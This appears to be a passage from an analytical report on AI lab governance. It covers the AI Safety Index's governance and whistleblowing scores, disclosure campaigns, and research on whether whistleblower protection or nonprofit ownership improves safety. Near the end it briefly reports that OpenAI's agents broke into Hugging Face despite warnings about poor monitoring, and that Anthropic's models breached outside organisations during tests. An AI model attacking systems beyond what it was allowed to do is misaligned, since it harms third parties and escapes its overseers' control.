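The Institute sets no fixed weights for the four indicators. Suppose two reviewers agree that a lab's structure deserves an A and its treatment of whistleblowers an F. If one counts structure as three-quarters of the grade and the other counts it as a quarter, the first gives a B and the second a D. The average is a C, the same grade a lab that is mediocre at everything would get. Outsiders cannot see the disagreement because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

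There is a case for leaving the weights to the reviewers. A fixed formula would have to set in advance how much a whistleblowing hotline counts relative to a trust, and companies could then pursue whichever points were easiest to get. But the Institute could keep that freedom for reviewers and still publish a separate grade for each indicator. The single letter grade does not show readers how a company did on whistleblowing alone, or on who controls the board.

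### The governance grades since July 2025

The table compares the July 2026 grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and in the institute's July 2025 edition.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | C- | C- |
| Meta | D- | D | D+ |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D+ | D- |
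| xAI | C- | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D+ | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

The July 2025 grades are not fully comparable with the later ones because that edition also counted lobbying on AI safety rules as part of governance. The change in method may partly explain why Anthropic fell from A- to B- that year and xAI fell from C- to D, although xAI's fall also followed the news that it had given up its benefit status.

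Some of the later changes are hard to trace to anything the companies did. DeepSeek and Z.ai both fell from D to F between December and July, although both had a policy score of 0.0 in each edition and the Institute knew of no retaliation at either. Reviewers disagreed about such companies, with some finding little to evaluate and others pointing out that there were no reported incidents. Robert Trager of Oxford University joined the panel for the 2026 edition, and the panel is small enough that one reviewer's view of missing evidence could change a grade.

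OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C while its policy score rose from 4.8 to 5.4. The reviewers thought its record did not match its policy and mentioned the dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, the product safety executive. They may have given her case more weight than the improvements to the policy.

### Rebuilding the score for whistleblowing policies

Policy quality is the only governance indicator for which the Institute publishes detailed scores, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. The staff took most of its 29 items from the EU's whistleblowing directive, International Chamber of Commerce guidelines, and ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems. They added a few items specific to AI.

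The items fall into five groups. The Institute's totals are consistent with averaging the items within each group and then averaging the five group scores. For Anthropic, this gives (8.25 + 7 + 3 + 0 + 10) ÷ 5 = 5.65, which the Institute printed as 5.7. The table repeats the calculation for the four highest-scoring companies.

| Group | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage (8 items) | 8.25 | 8.38 | 6.38 | 6.88 |
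| Protection from retaliation (7 items) | 7.00 | 7.43 | 7.86 | 5.71 |
| Investigations (5 items) | 3.00 | 5.60 | 5.00 | 1.60 |
| System governance, such as audits and training (5 items) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| AI safety provisions (4 items) | 10.00 | 5.50 | 10.00 | 7.50 |
| **Average of the five groups** | 5.65 | 5.38 | 5.85 | 4.74 |
| **Total the Institute printed** | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| **Average of all 29 items** | 5.86 | 5.83 | 5.90 | 4.93 |

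Google's printed total appears to be wrong. Google has a 10 for each of the four AI safety items, but the Future of Life Institute printed 9 as the group score. The 9 is probably left over from the previous edition, whose item table gave Google two 10s and two 8s. With the correct 10, Google's total rises to 5.85 and it overtakes Anthropic.

Two other totals also do not match their item scores. xAI's items give about 1.2, but the printed total is 1.0, and Mistral's give 0.1, but the printed total is 0.5. These errors are small, and readers can find them only because the Institute published every item score.

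The ranking also depends on how one averages the scores. There are eight items on reporting channels and only four on AI safety, so under the Institute's method each AI safety item counts twice as much as each channel item. That favours Anthropic over OpenAI, because Anthropic got all 40 points on AI safety and OpenAI only 22. If all 29 items count equally, the three companies are almost level, with 171 points out of 290 for Google, 170 for Anthropic and 169 for OpenAI, and three more points on any one item would put OpenAI first.

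Graders could easily have scored several items differently. For example, OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way communication, down from 10 in the previous edition, even though its policy describes such a system. Restoring the 10 would raise its total to 5.63.

OpenAI also got full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, but its deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct. For a safety concern, both items would score 0 and the total would drop to about 4.6.

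The scores separate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from the rest, with Meta some way behind them. The three labs' scores are far too close to show which has the best policy.

### Points for survey answers

Google comes first on the corrected figures, although it has not published a detailed policy. The Institute gave it only 2 out of 10 for accessibility, but each item on channels has so little weight that the missing 8 points lowered Google's total by just 0.2. Many of its other points are based on answers it gave in the late 2025 survey, and nobody outside the company can check those answers.

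In 2026 Google told the Institute that nothing had changed since the previous year, but 11 of Google's 29 item scores changed, ten of them upwards. The Institute may have read Google's public code of conduct more generously the second time, or applied a different standard to the same answers.

It did not accept all of those answers. Google claimed that it acknowledges reports within 7 days and reaches an outcome within 90, but it got 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback. Full marks on both would have given Google a score of about 6.6, well above every other lab's. A grader could reasonably refuse to credit unpublished deadlines, but should then also refuse Google's 10 for protecting disclosures to the media, which depends on an unpublished policy too.

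Anthropic's scores suggest that Google might lose points for some protections if it published its policy. In the previous edition's table, Anthropic got 0 for accessibility, 10 for protecting disclosures to the media and 7 for a separate channel for complaints about executives. By July 2026 Anthropic's policy was public, and the Institute's staff gave the company 0 for both media disclosures and the separate channel.

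Anthropic's total still rose from 4.7 to 5.7 because it scored better on accessibility, an outside reporting service and the resources available to investigators. The comparison is imperfect because the published policy covers only breaches of Anthropic's safety framework, and the missing promises may be in its internal policies. Even so, a company that promises a lot in a survey takes some risk by publishing its policy, because readers can check whether the two match.

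Meta gained the most from answering the survey. It had not replied to the previous one, according to Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025). After it replied in 2026, its policy score rose from 2.2 to 4.7. About 1.5 points of that rise came from the AI safety provisions, where its score went from 0 to 30 out of 40, although Meta had described its protocol for AI risks as still in development.

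### What a low score can mean

When the Institute has no information on an item, the company gets 0. This is a sensible incentive to disclose, since a company can often supply the missing information by answering an e-mail. But a 0 may then mean either that employees have no protection or that outsiders don't know whether they do.

In the group on system governance, Meta got 10 points for its training programme, and no other company got any points, even for having a policy on how long it keeps reports. A company of Google's size almost certainly has rules on keeping records. The group makes up a fifth of the total, so leaving such routine matters undisclosed lowers nearly every company's score by a similar amount.

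Mistral's very low score has a different limitation, which is that it measures only what the company promises, not what the law guarantees. EU law gives Mistral's staff in Paris a right to go to the press under certain conditions. Anthropic's staff in San Francisco don't get that right from American law or, on the Institute's reading, from their company's published policy.

A company can treat critics badly and still get a decent score. Meta scores 4.7 while it enforces a gag order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former policy director. Only one item concerns non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, and a 0 on it lowers a company's score by at most 0.29 points. The reviewers did count the gag order against Meta when they gave it a D+, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company "align culture with policy".

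### Ownership gets a description, not a score

The reviewers see a short description of each company's structure and no numbers. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each get at least a paragraph. The entry for Google DeepMind is "For-profit company (part of Google)", and the entries for Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral are even shorter.

These entries omit important facts. Meta's, for example, does not mention that Mark Zuckerberg's special shares let him outvote all other shareholders combined. A reviewer who did not already know this would have no reason to treat Meta differently from a company whose shareholders could replace its directors. The index therefore rewards labs for having an unusual structure but does little to distinguish among those with ordinary structures.

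The Institute reused its July 2025 description of Anthropic without changes. That description covers the trust's 2023 design, including the clause that would let a supermajority of stockholders change that design. It could not cover the founders' 50.1% of the general vote, which became public only in October 2026. Anthropic received its B before its founders had that power, and the next panel might well grade the new arrangement differently.

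Some of the most useful findings about control appear elsewhere in the index, under safety frameworks, where the reviewers ask who is responsible for each risk and who can stop a release. The Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. One criticism of Meta was that its framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions. A lab could have an exemplary charter and still leave every release to its chief executive, so a reader needs both parts of the index to judge whether anyone can overrule management.

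### Which cases count against a company

Under the Institute's standard for reporting culture, a company should have no credible retaliation cases in the past 24 months and an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Reviewers should give evidence from the past two years twice the weight of older evidence. The Institute's evidence on the nine companies includes no such survey, so reviewers have to rely mainly on disputes that reached the press.

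Many of those disputes have little to do with AI safety. One of the Google cases involves Victoria Woodall, a sales employee in Britain who reported a manager for showing clients a nude photograph of his wife. She said Google then made her redundant in retaliation, but a judge dismissed all three of her claims. An AI engineer has also brought a claim against Google in Britain over his protests against its military work for Israel, and Google disputes his account. In the main case against Alibaba, the company dismissed an employee in 2021 who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault.

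Such cases are relevant because a company that punishes people for reporting harassment might also punish them for reporting a dangerous model. But large companies with hundreds of business lines will have more cases than a small lab that only builds models. The Institute found no public cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and none at Anthropic since the summer of 2025. For the reasons given earlier, this absence is weak evidence. The reviewers cited "retaliation complaints" against DeepMind, but outsiders cannot tell how much weight they gave to a complaint that had failed in court.

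### The reviewers

The same reviewer may grade a company in several domains, so the six grades are not independent. Anthropic leads in five of the six. A reviewer who admires its safety research might unconsciously read the terms of its trust more charitably. A separate panel for each domain would help, but recruiting enough experts without ties to the companies would be hard.

The Institute assigns reviewers to domains according to their expertise. According to their published biographies, the reviewers have a lot of experience in machine learning and AI policy, but none specializes in corporate or employment law. This gap matters for the governance grade, which depends on details such as who can amend a trust and whether a policy binds the company.

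The Institute also has strong views. When it released the July index, its chair, Max Tegmark, described AI companies as "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One of the reviewers, Stuart Russell, had endorsed the 2024 letter that asked labs for whistleblower protections. A lab with a poor grade can allege bias, but the complaint has limited force while the Institute publishes evidence that anyone can check.

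The grades for Chinese companies need more caution. In July 2025 the Institute warned that it scores companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture. It now gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain. For whistleblowing, it tells them in a single sentence that China has no protective framework, so the Chinese labs' poor grades on whistleblowing may reflect their country as well as their own choices.

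### AIWI's campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025 AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, began the Publish Your Policies campaign with academics and other nonprofits. At the time, OpenAI was the only major lab that had published its whistleblowing policy. AIWI argued that outsiders could not assess a whistleblowing system without reading its policy, and that companies such as Heineken, the bank ABN Amro and the chip-equipment maker ASML already published theirs.

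AIWI rates six companies on how much they disclose, using three levels:

- Level 0 is minimal disclosure, such as a statement that a policy exists, a general promise not to retaliate, and a contact address.
- Level 1 requires the policy itself, including who may report, what they may report, how investigations work and what rights people have to go outside the company.
- Level 2 requires evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the outcomes, complaints of retaliation, and whether staff know about the system and trust it.

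AIWI asks every lab to reach at least Level 1. In June 2026, its table still listed only OpenAI at that level. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI were at Level 0, and no lab was at Level 2.

Anthropic's place in that table is debatable, because in December 2025 it had published its policy on breaches of the RSP. The Future of Life Institute counts Anthropic as one of two labs with a public policy. AIWI may have withheld the higher rating because Anthropic's other whistleblowing policies remain private, but the campaign's text still listed OpenAI as the only exception, so AIWI may not have updated it. No other lab appears to have followed, so the campaign has had one partial success among the five companies that had not published.

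AIWI rates only disclosure, and it says explicitly that a bad policy can reach Level 1. Its list of what belongs at that level includes a clear statement that the policy creates enforceable rights. OpenAI's policy has no such statement, but OpenAI still qualifies because AIWI treats the items on its list as examples. A Level 1 rating therefore confirms that people can read the policy, but they still have to judge its quality themselves.

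Publishing a whistleblowing policy is also a weak sign of good intentions when it follows a scandal. AIWI names Volkswagen, Apple and OpenAI as companies that published their policies after misconduct or public pressure. A lab that published the same policy without such pressure would deserve more credit.

Level 2 would be much more informative because it covers what happens to people who use the system. Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. Even an excellent policy is of little use to someone who has never heard of it, and outsiders could not discover this problem by reading the policy.

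### Other assessors

AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what leading labs do to avert catastrophic risks. He last updated it on 15 September 2025, so it predates OpenAI's recapitalisation, California's SB 53 taking effect and Anthropic's listing. It is now mainly useful as a record of what the labs were doing at that time.

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates the labs' published safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. Under risk governance, it considers whether a company names people responsible for each risk, has independent oversight, maintains a culture that supports safety, and reports incidents openly. These ratings complement a reading of the charter because they cover decisions about particular models. But SaferAI assesses the commitments in a framework, and executives may not follow them.

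The assessors are only partly independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The Institute also takes information on safety research from AI Lab Watch, and AIWI supported its work on whistleblowing policies. If one assessor misreads a document, the error could spread to the others, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than agreement among fully independent assessors.

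Outsiders can grade a lab against the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 8.3 gives examples of a healthy risk culture, such as telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy and making the policy easy to find, perhaps on its website. An outsider can quickly check the website, but the yearly notice is harder to verify without asking an employee. Since both are only examples, a signatory might satisfy the measure in some other way.

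### A checklist of documents

An outsider who does not want to rely on anyone's grades can obtain most of the underlying documents. The table lists the main ones.

| Document | Where to get it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | The state where the company is incorporated | Benefit status, classes of shares, who elects the directors | Terms in separate agreements, such as a trust or voting agreement |
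| Share prospectus and later filings | The SEC, for companies listed in America | Who holds the votes, and which risks the company admits | How founders and trustees would act in a dispute |
| OpenAI's memorandum with California | The state's Attorney General | The Foundation's powers, and when it must give notice | What the safety committee decides in private |
| Whistleblowing policy | The company's website, if it has published one | Who may report what, to whom, and any deadlines | Whether the company keeps its promises |
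| Safety framework | The company's website | Who decides on a release, and what should trigger precautions | Whether a particular decision followed the rules |
| Survey answers | The appendix to the AI Safety Index | What a company claims about its unpublished policies | Whether the claims are true |
| Court and tribunal records | The court | Dated allegations, the company's reply, sometimes internal messages | Disputes that ended in arbitration or a private settlement |

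Company documents can go out of date, as xAI's did when it dropped its benefit status, so outsiders should order the latest certificate and ask for every amendment. They should also save a copy of any policy that a company revises often, such as Anthropic's RSP, because later readers will need the old wording to judge whether the company broke the policy.

Outsiders can also compare documents that the company wrote for different readers. A company risks little by exaggerating in a survey answer, but it can face lawsuits for misleading investors in a prospectus. If the two differ on who controls the board, the prospectus is more reliable.

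The table omits the severance agreement because companies rarely publish it, and OpenAI's became public only through the press. An outsider can still ask several former employees whether they signed a non-disparagement clause and whether they can discuss it. One person may decline for personal reasons, but if most say they cannot discuss it, the lab probably has a clause that its published policy does not mention.

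## Is there evidence that either feature makes a lab safer?

Nobody appears to have measured whether whistleblower protection or non-shareholder governance makes a frontier lab safer. Research on other industries suggests that paying whistleblowers deters fraud, and that companies whose staff report more problems internally face fewer lawsuits. The evidence for legal protection without payment is weaker. Nonprofit ownership seems to help in some settings. The labs' conduct in 2026 provides little evidence either way, because labs with and without these features retreated from the same safety promise.

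### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and removed those that involved smaller companies, were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. For each remaining case, they found about 800 news articles and identified who had first revealed the alleged fraud.

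Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. The employee share is well below the 40% that AIWI cites for whistleblowers, perhaps because Dyck and colleagues credit only whoever started the exposure. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than the famous whistleblower Sherron Watkins, because the newspaper raised the issue first.

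Dyck and colleagues' results for legal protection are discouraging. Although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected whistleblowers, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% before the Act to 13% afterwards. They suggest that keeping a job may be little comfort to someone whose colleagues shun her and whose career has stalled. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their duties change significantly.

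The fall in employees' share is weaker evidence against the Act than it looks, because their share can fall even if they expose as many frauds as before. If employees exposed 18 frauds both before and after the Act, while everyone else's total rose from 82 to 120, employees' share would drop from 18% to 13%. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, after new rules gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. The sample also ends only about two years after the Act passed.

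Money seems to have made a bigger difference. Someone who exposes a fraud against the American government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and health care is one of the few industries where the government is a major customer. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. Frivolous lawsuits were less common in health care than in other industries, so the rewards did not seem to encourage baseless claims.

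Lab employees come across problems in their normal work, which is the main advantage that Dyck and colleagues attribute to employees in general. But they usually have no reward for reporting those problems. Neither California's SB 53 nor the Senate's whistleblower bill would pay them for it. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, so even if California gave an employee 30% of a fine, she would get at most $300,000. The employee in the earlier example could lose $2 million in unvested shares. If the model was dangerous but lawful, there would be no fine to share.

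### Whether rewards prevent fraud

Preventing fraud is more useful than exposing it. Since 2011, the SEC has offered whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The offer applied to all listed companies at almost the same time, so researchers had no obvious comparison group.

Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, found that the likelihood of accounting fraud at companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards fell by 12% to 22% relative to companies already covered by state laws. Those laws, which only some states had, rewarded people who exposed fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested. Managers of those companies already had reason to fear whistleblowers, so the new federal reward should have changed their behaviour less. The sample covered more than 1,800 companies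 between 2008 and 2014, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*.

The effect is modest in absolute terms. Berger and Lee combine the midpoint of their range, 17%, with a rough estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud. On those figures, the reward prevents fraud at about 1.9% of such companies. They did not assess the programme's costs.

The study estimated the likelihood of fraud rather than counting actual cases, because many frauds remain hidden. It used the F-score, a formula that estimates from a company's accounts how likely the company is to have manipulated them. There is no comparable formula for a lab's safety tests.

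The finding applies best to false statements in published safety reports. California can fine a lab for those, and managers can avoid the fine by checking the figures before publication. Apart from bad publicity, managers have less to fear from a whistleblower when the danger they know about breaks no law.

### Companies whose staff report more

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) used data from a provider of internal reporting systems to analyse nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

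CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), which summarises an earlier version of the study, gives the size of the effect. Companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years. They had no more reports to regulators, so there was no sign that encouraging people to report concerns internally led more of them to report externally.

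Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. If misconduct alone explained the number of reports, those companies should have had more lawsuits. The finding fits their view that reports help managers fix problems early. But good managers might both encourage staff to speak up and avoid lawsuits in other ways, in which case the reports would be a sign of good management and not the cause of fewer lawsuits.

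Labs may be less likely than most companies to benefit from internal reporting systems. Fast-growing companies and those with weaker governance use these systems less, according to a passage from Stubben and Welch in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment*. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi considered disappointing. Few of the listed companies in the study can have grown nearly that fast.

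A reporting system can also make a company look better than it is. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory experiment, examined systems that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, as most do in practice. Such a system may give an impression of compliance while misconduct remains common. For example, OpenAI's executives answered warnings before the Hugging Face attack, but nothing changed. A reporting system would still record those warnings as dealt with.

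The outcomes in these studies are also poor substitutes for AI safety. Lawsuits over harassment, theft and accounting are common enough to compare across a thousand companies. A catastrophic AI accident might happen once or never, so a lab could run a serious risk for years and still have very few lawsuits.

### Companies that foundations own

Nonprofit foundations own many large companies in northern Europe. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industries between 2003 and 2020. The foundation-owned companies had better environmental and social ratings. They kept up their environmental and social efforts during the 2008 financial crisis and committed to larger emission cuts after the Paris climate agreement.

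Companies owned by charitable foundations tended to have higher ratings than those owned by family foundations, according to *Research*, Copenhagen Business School's summary of the study. The higher ratings did not come at the expense of financial performance.

The financial crisis result is the most relevant to AI, because a lab's governance matters most when caution becomes expensive. But treating workers well or cutting emissions is rather different from delaying the product a company's whole business depends on. Environmental and social ratings also rely heavily on companies' own disclosures, as does the AI Safety Index.

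*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), a study of Danish companies, found that foundations are stable owners and that the companies they own borrow less and replace their managers less often. A *Corrigendum* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2019) added that nine industrial foundations had helped to fund the project, which is a reason for some caution about interpreting the results favourably. A company may keep its managers for a long time because its owners are patient, or because the owners rarely challenge them. The second would be a serious weakness at a lab, where the nonprofit or trust is supposed to challenge management over dangerous releases.

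These studies are more useful for judging the OpenAI Foundation than Anthropic's trust, which has no financial stake in the company it oversees.

### Nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes

Nursing homes provide a much larger sample. Many residents cannot easily judge their care or move elsewhere, and the public has similar trouble judging a lab's safety work. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) describes an analysis that combined 82 studies. Nonprofit homes scored about 11% better on staffing, and pressure ulcers were about 9% less common there. The nonprofits also did slightly better on physical restraint use and government inspections, but chance could explain those differences.

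Researchers can't randomly assign owners to nursing homes, so two American studies used distance to approximate random assignment. If people tend to choose a home near them, those who live closer to a nonprofit are more likely to enter one, for reasons that may have little to do with their health. The two studies included almost 14,000 homes, and both found that residents of for-profit homes went to hospital more often than residents of nonprofits.

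Other researchers followed homes that changed owners. Some measures of quality fell after homes became for-profit. Homes that became nonprofit generally improved, but the improvement started before the change, so the new form of ownership cannot fully explain it.

The results also vary by country. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* (Winblad, Blomqvist and Karlsson, 2017) found no significant difference in quality between nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes in Sweden.

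Of these studies, the nursing-home research provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns a different kind of organisation. A for-profit home can pay its owners more by employing fewer nurses, whereas a nonprofit home has no owners to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic have shareholders who want profits, although a nonprofit oversees OpenAI and a trust oversees Anthropic. The evidence would apply more directly to an entirely nonprofit lab, as OpenAI was until 2019.

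Ronald and colleagues add that where for-profit homes dominate, some nonprofits start to behave like commercial competitors and put revenue ahead of quality. This is a concern for anyone relying on one or two labs with unusual governance in an industry of ordinary companies. In February 2026, Anthropic cited its competitors' behaviour when it weakened its safety framework.

### The trust and Anthropic's pledge to pause

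In earlier versions of the RSP, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others kept going, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It turned some of its promises into recommendations for the whole industry.

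Anthropic's old promise was less firm than many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

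Williams and Freund still see a loss, because breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a report that admits an unacceptable risk and justifies the release anyway will attract less attention. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. That is reasonable, but it also means that outsiders had given Anthropic credit for a partly illusory commitment.

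Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed that rule, the directors approved version 3.0 and the trustees had a chance to object beforehand. At least one director defended the change publicly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to being tied "to the mast".

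This is evidence that the trust does not guarantee a strict safety policy, but it does not show that the trust is powerless. The trustees may have used their judgement and agreed that pausing unilaterally would do more harm than good, a conclusion many safety advocates dislike. If they objected and the board went ahead anyway, the trust looks much weaker. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing what advice the trustees gave.

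Version 3.0 also gave the trust a new role. Williams and Freund explain that the board and the trust must both approve any risk report that justifies a release partly by its marginal risk, meaning the danger the model adds to what other companies' models already pose. For example, if a rival's public model can break into the test version of a water utility's network in 5 of 20 attempts, Anthropic could argue that releasing a model that succeeds in 6 of 20 adds little danger. The trust's direct power to approve these reports comes from a policy that Anthropic can revise, not from the trust's share.

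The new policy may help whistleblowers too. Anthropic promised to share unredacted risk reports with staff who have regular clearance. An evaluator with that clearance could check whether the report contained the true figure (6 of 20) or the false one (0).

### Labs without either structure

According to Axios, the AI Safety Index's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds.

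| Company | Nonprofit or trust with power over the board | Public whistleblowing policy | Earlier commitment to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | In part | Weakened or eliminated |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Weakened or eliminated |
| Google DeepMind | No | No detailed policy | Weakened or eliminated |
| Meta | No | No detailed policy | Weakened or eliminated |

If either feature reliably protected such commitments, Anthropic and OpenAI should have kept theirs longer or given up less than the other two companies. The comparison is crude, because it treats every weakening as equal and a lab that had promised more had more to withdraw. But it suggests that competition affected all four companies, regardless of who elected their directors. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help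 from regulators.

Labs of both kinds also held models back. OpenAI paused training in August and September 2026 and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Google and Meta delayed or withheld models too. Companies may delay a model for technical or commercial reasons, so the number of delays is a poor measure of caution.

OpenAI's decisions support the case for nonprofit control only if the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee ordered them, or if management expected it to. The committee has express power over releases but not training, so a training pause would more naturally come from management. Managers also had reasons to stop that would apply at an ordinary company. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers.

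One case of the committee stopping a release that management wanted would be far better evidence than several pauses that both supported. The clearest known case of an independent board overruling a lab's management is still the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023. According to OpenAI's later review, the removal was not about product safety.

### Incidents with victims and dangers without them

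In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests the same year. The victim of such an attack may find traces of it in its own systems and can announce it without help from anyone at the lab. A lab that expects the victim to do so also has a reason to disclose the attack.

The public learned only after the Hugging Face attack that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. Under the rule Dyck and colleagues used, the employees would not count as having exposed the attack. But they did reveal that OpenAI's executives had known about the weakness, which Hugging Face could not have learned from its own records.

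Even if insiders exposed none of the year's attacks, that would be weak evidence about the value of whistleblower protection. A company can notice a break-in to its network, but nobody outside a lab can tell that a figure in an internal summary is false. The evaluator's result of 6 of 20 has no victim before the release, and never will if no attacker misuses the model. The public therefore hears mostly about dangers that have already hurt someone, while insiders are most useful for exposing dangers that haven't.

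SB 53 had also been in force for only about seven months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and a report to California's Attorney General might never appear in the press.

### Cause and effect

Two of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have non-shareholder governance, and both were among the three with the highest overall grades in July 2026. There would be a one in twelve chance of this even if governance structure were unrelated to the grades. The comparison is also partly circular, because governance counts towards the overall grade.

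A bigger problem is that the same people chose the structure and the safety policy. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, introduced both the trust and the RSP in 2023. People who worry about catastrophic risk are likely to want both, so Anthropic might be just as careful without the trust. The same problem applies to the nursing homes that improved before they became nonprofit.

Comparing a company's behaviour before and after its governance changed would help, because many of its people and habits stay the same. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in 2024, OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and Anthropic's founders gained their special votes in 2026. But over that period the models also became much more capable, competition grew, and California's law took effect, so nobody could say with confidence whether governance or one of these other changes had affected a lab's behaviour.

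Berger and Lee overcame a similar problem because some companies in their sample were already subject to a state reward law. Whistleblower laws for AI also differ by state, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco and came under SB 53 on the same day. There is no comparable group of frontier labs that the law does not cover.

The labs also copy one another. Williams and Freund note that 11 other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and that many modelled theirs on the RSP. If the trust made Anthropic more careful in 2023, some of the benefit may have spread to Google and Meta. Comparing the companies would then understate the trust's effect. Williams and Freund also fear that competitors will use version 3.0 of the RSP as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

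Some of the most important effects may leave no public record. Managers may never propose a risky launch if they expect directors to reject it, and managers who fear whistleblowers may correct their accounts before anyone reports them. Outsiders cannot distinguish a board that deters bad proposals from one that approves whatever it receives.

The labs could make the difference easier to see without revealing trade secrets. Each year, OpenAI's safety committee could publish how many releases it reviewed, how many it delayed or stopped, and how often management disagreed. Anthropic's trust could do the same for the risk reports that need its approval. A year with no disagreements would still be ambiguous, but if trustees or committee members stopped one launch against management's wishes, that would be better evidence than anything the labs disclosed in 2026.
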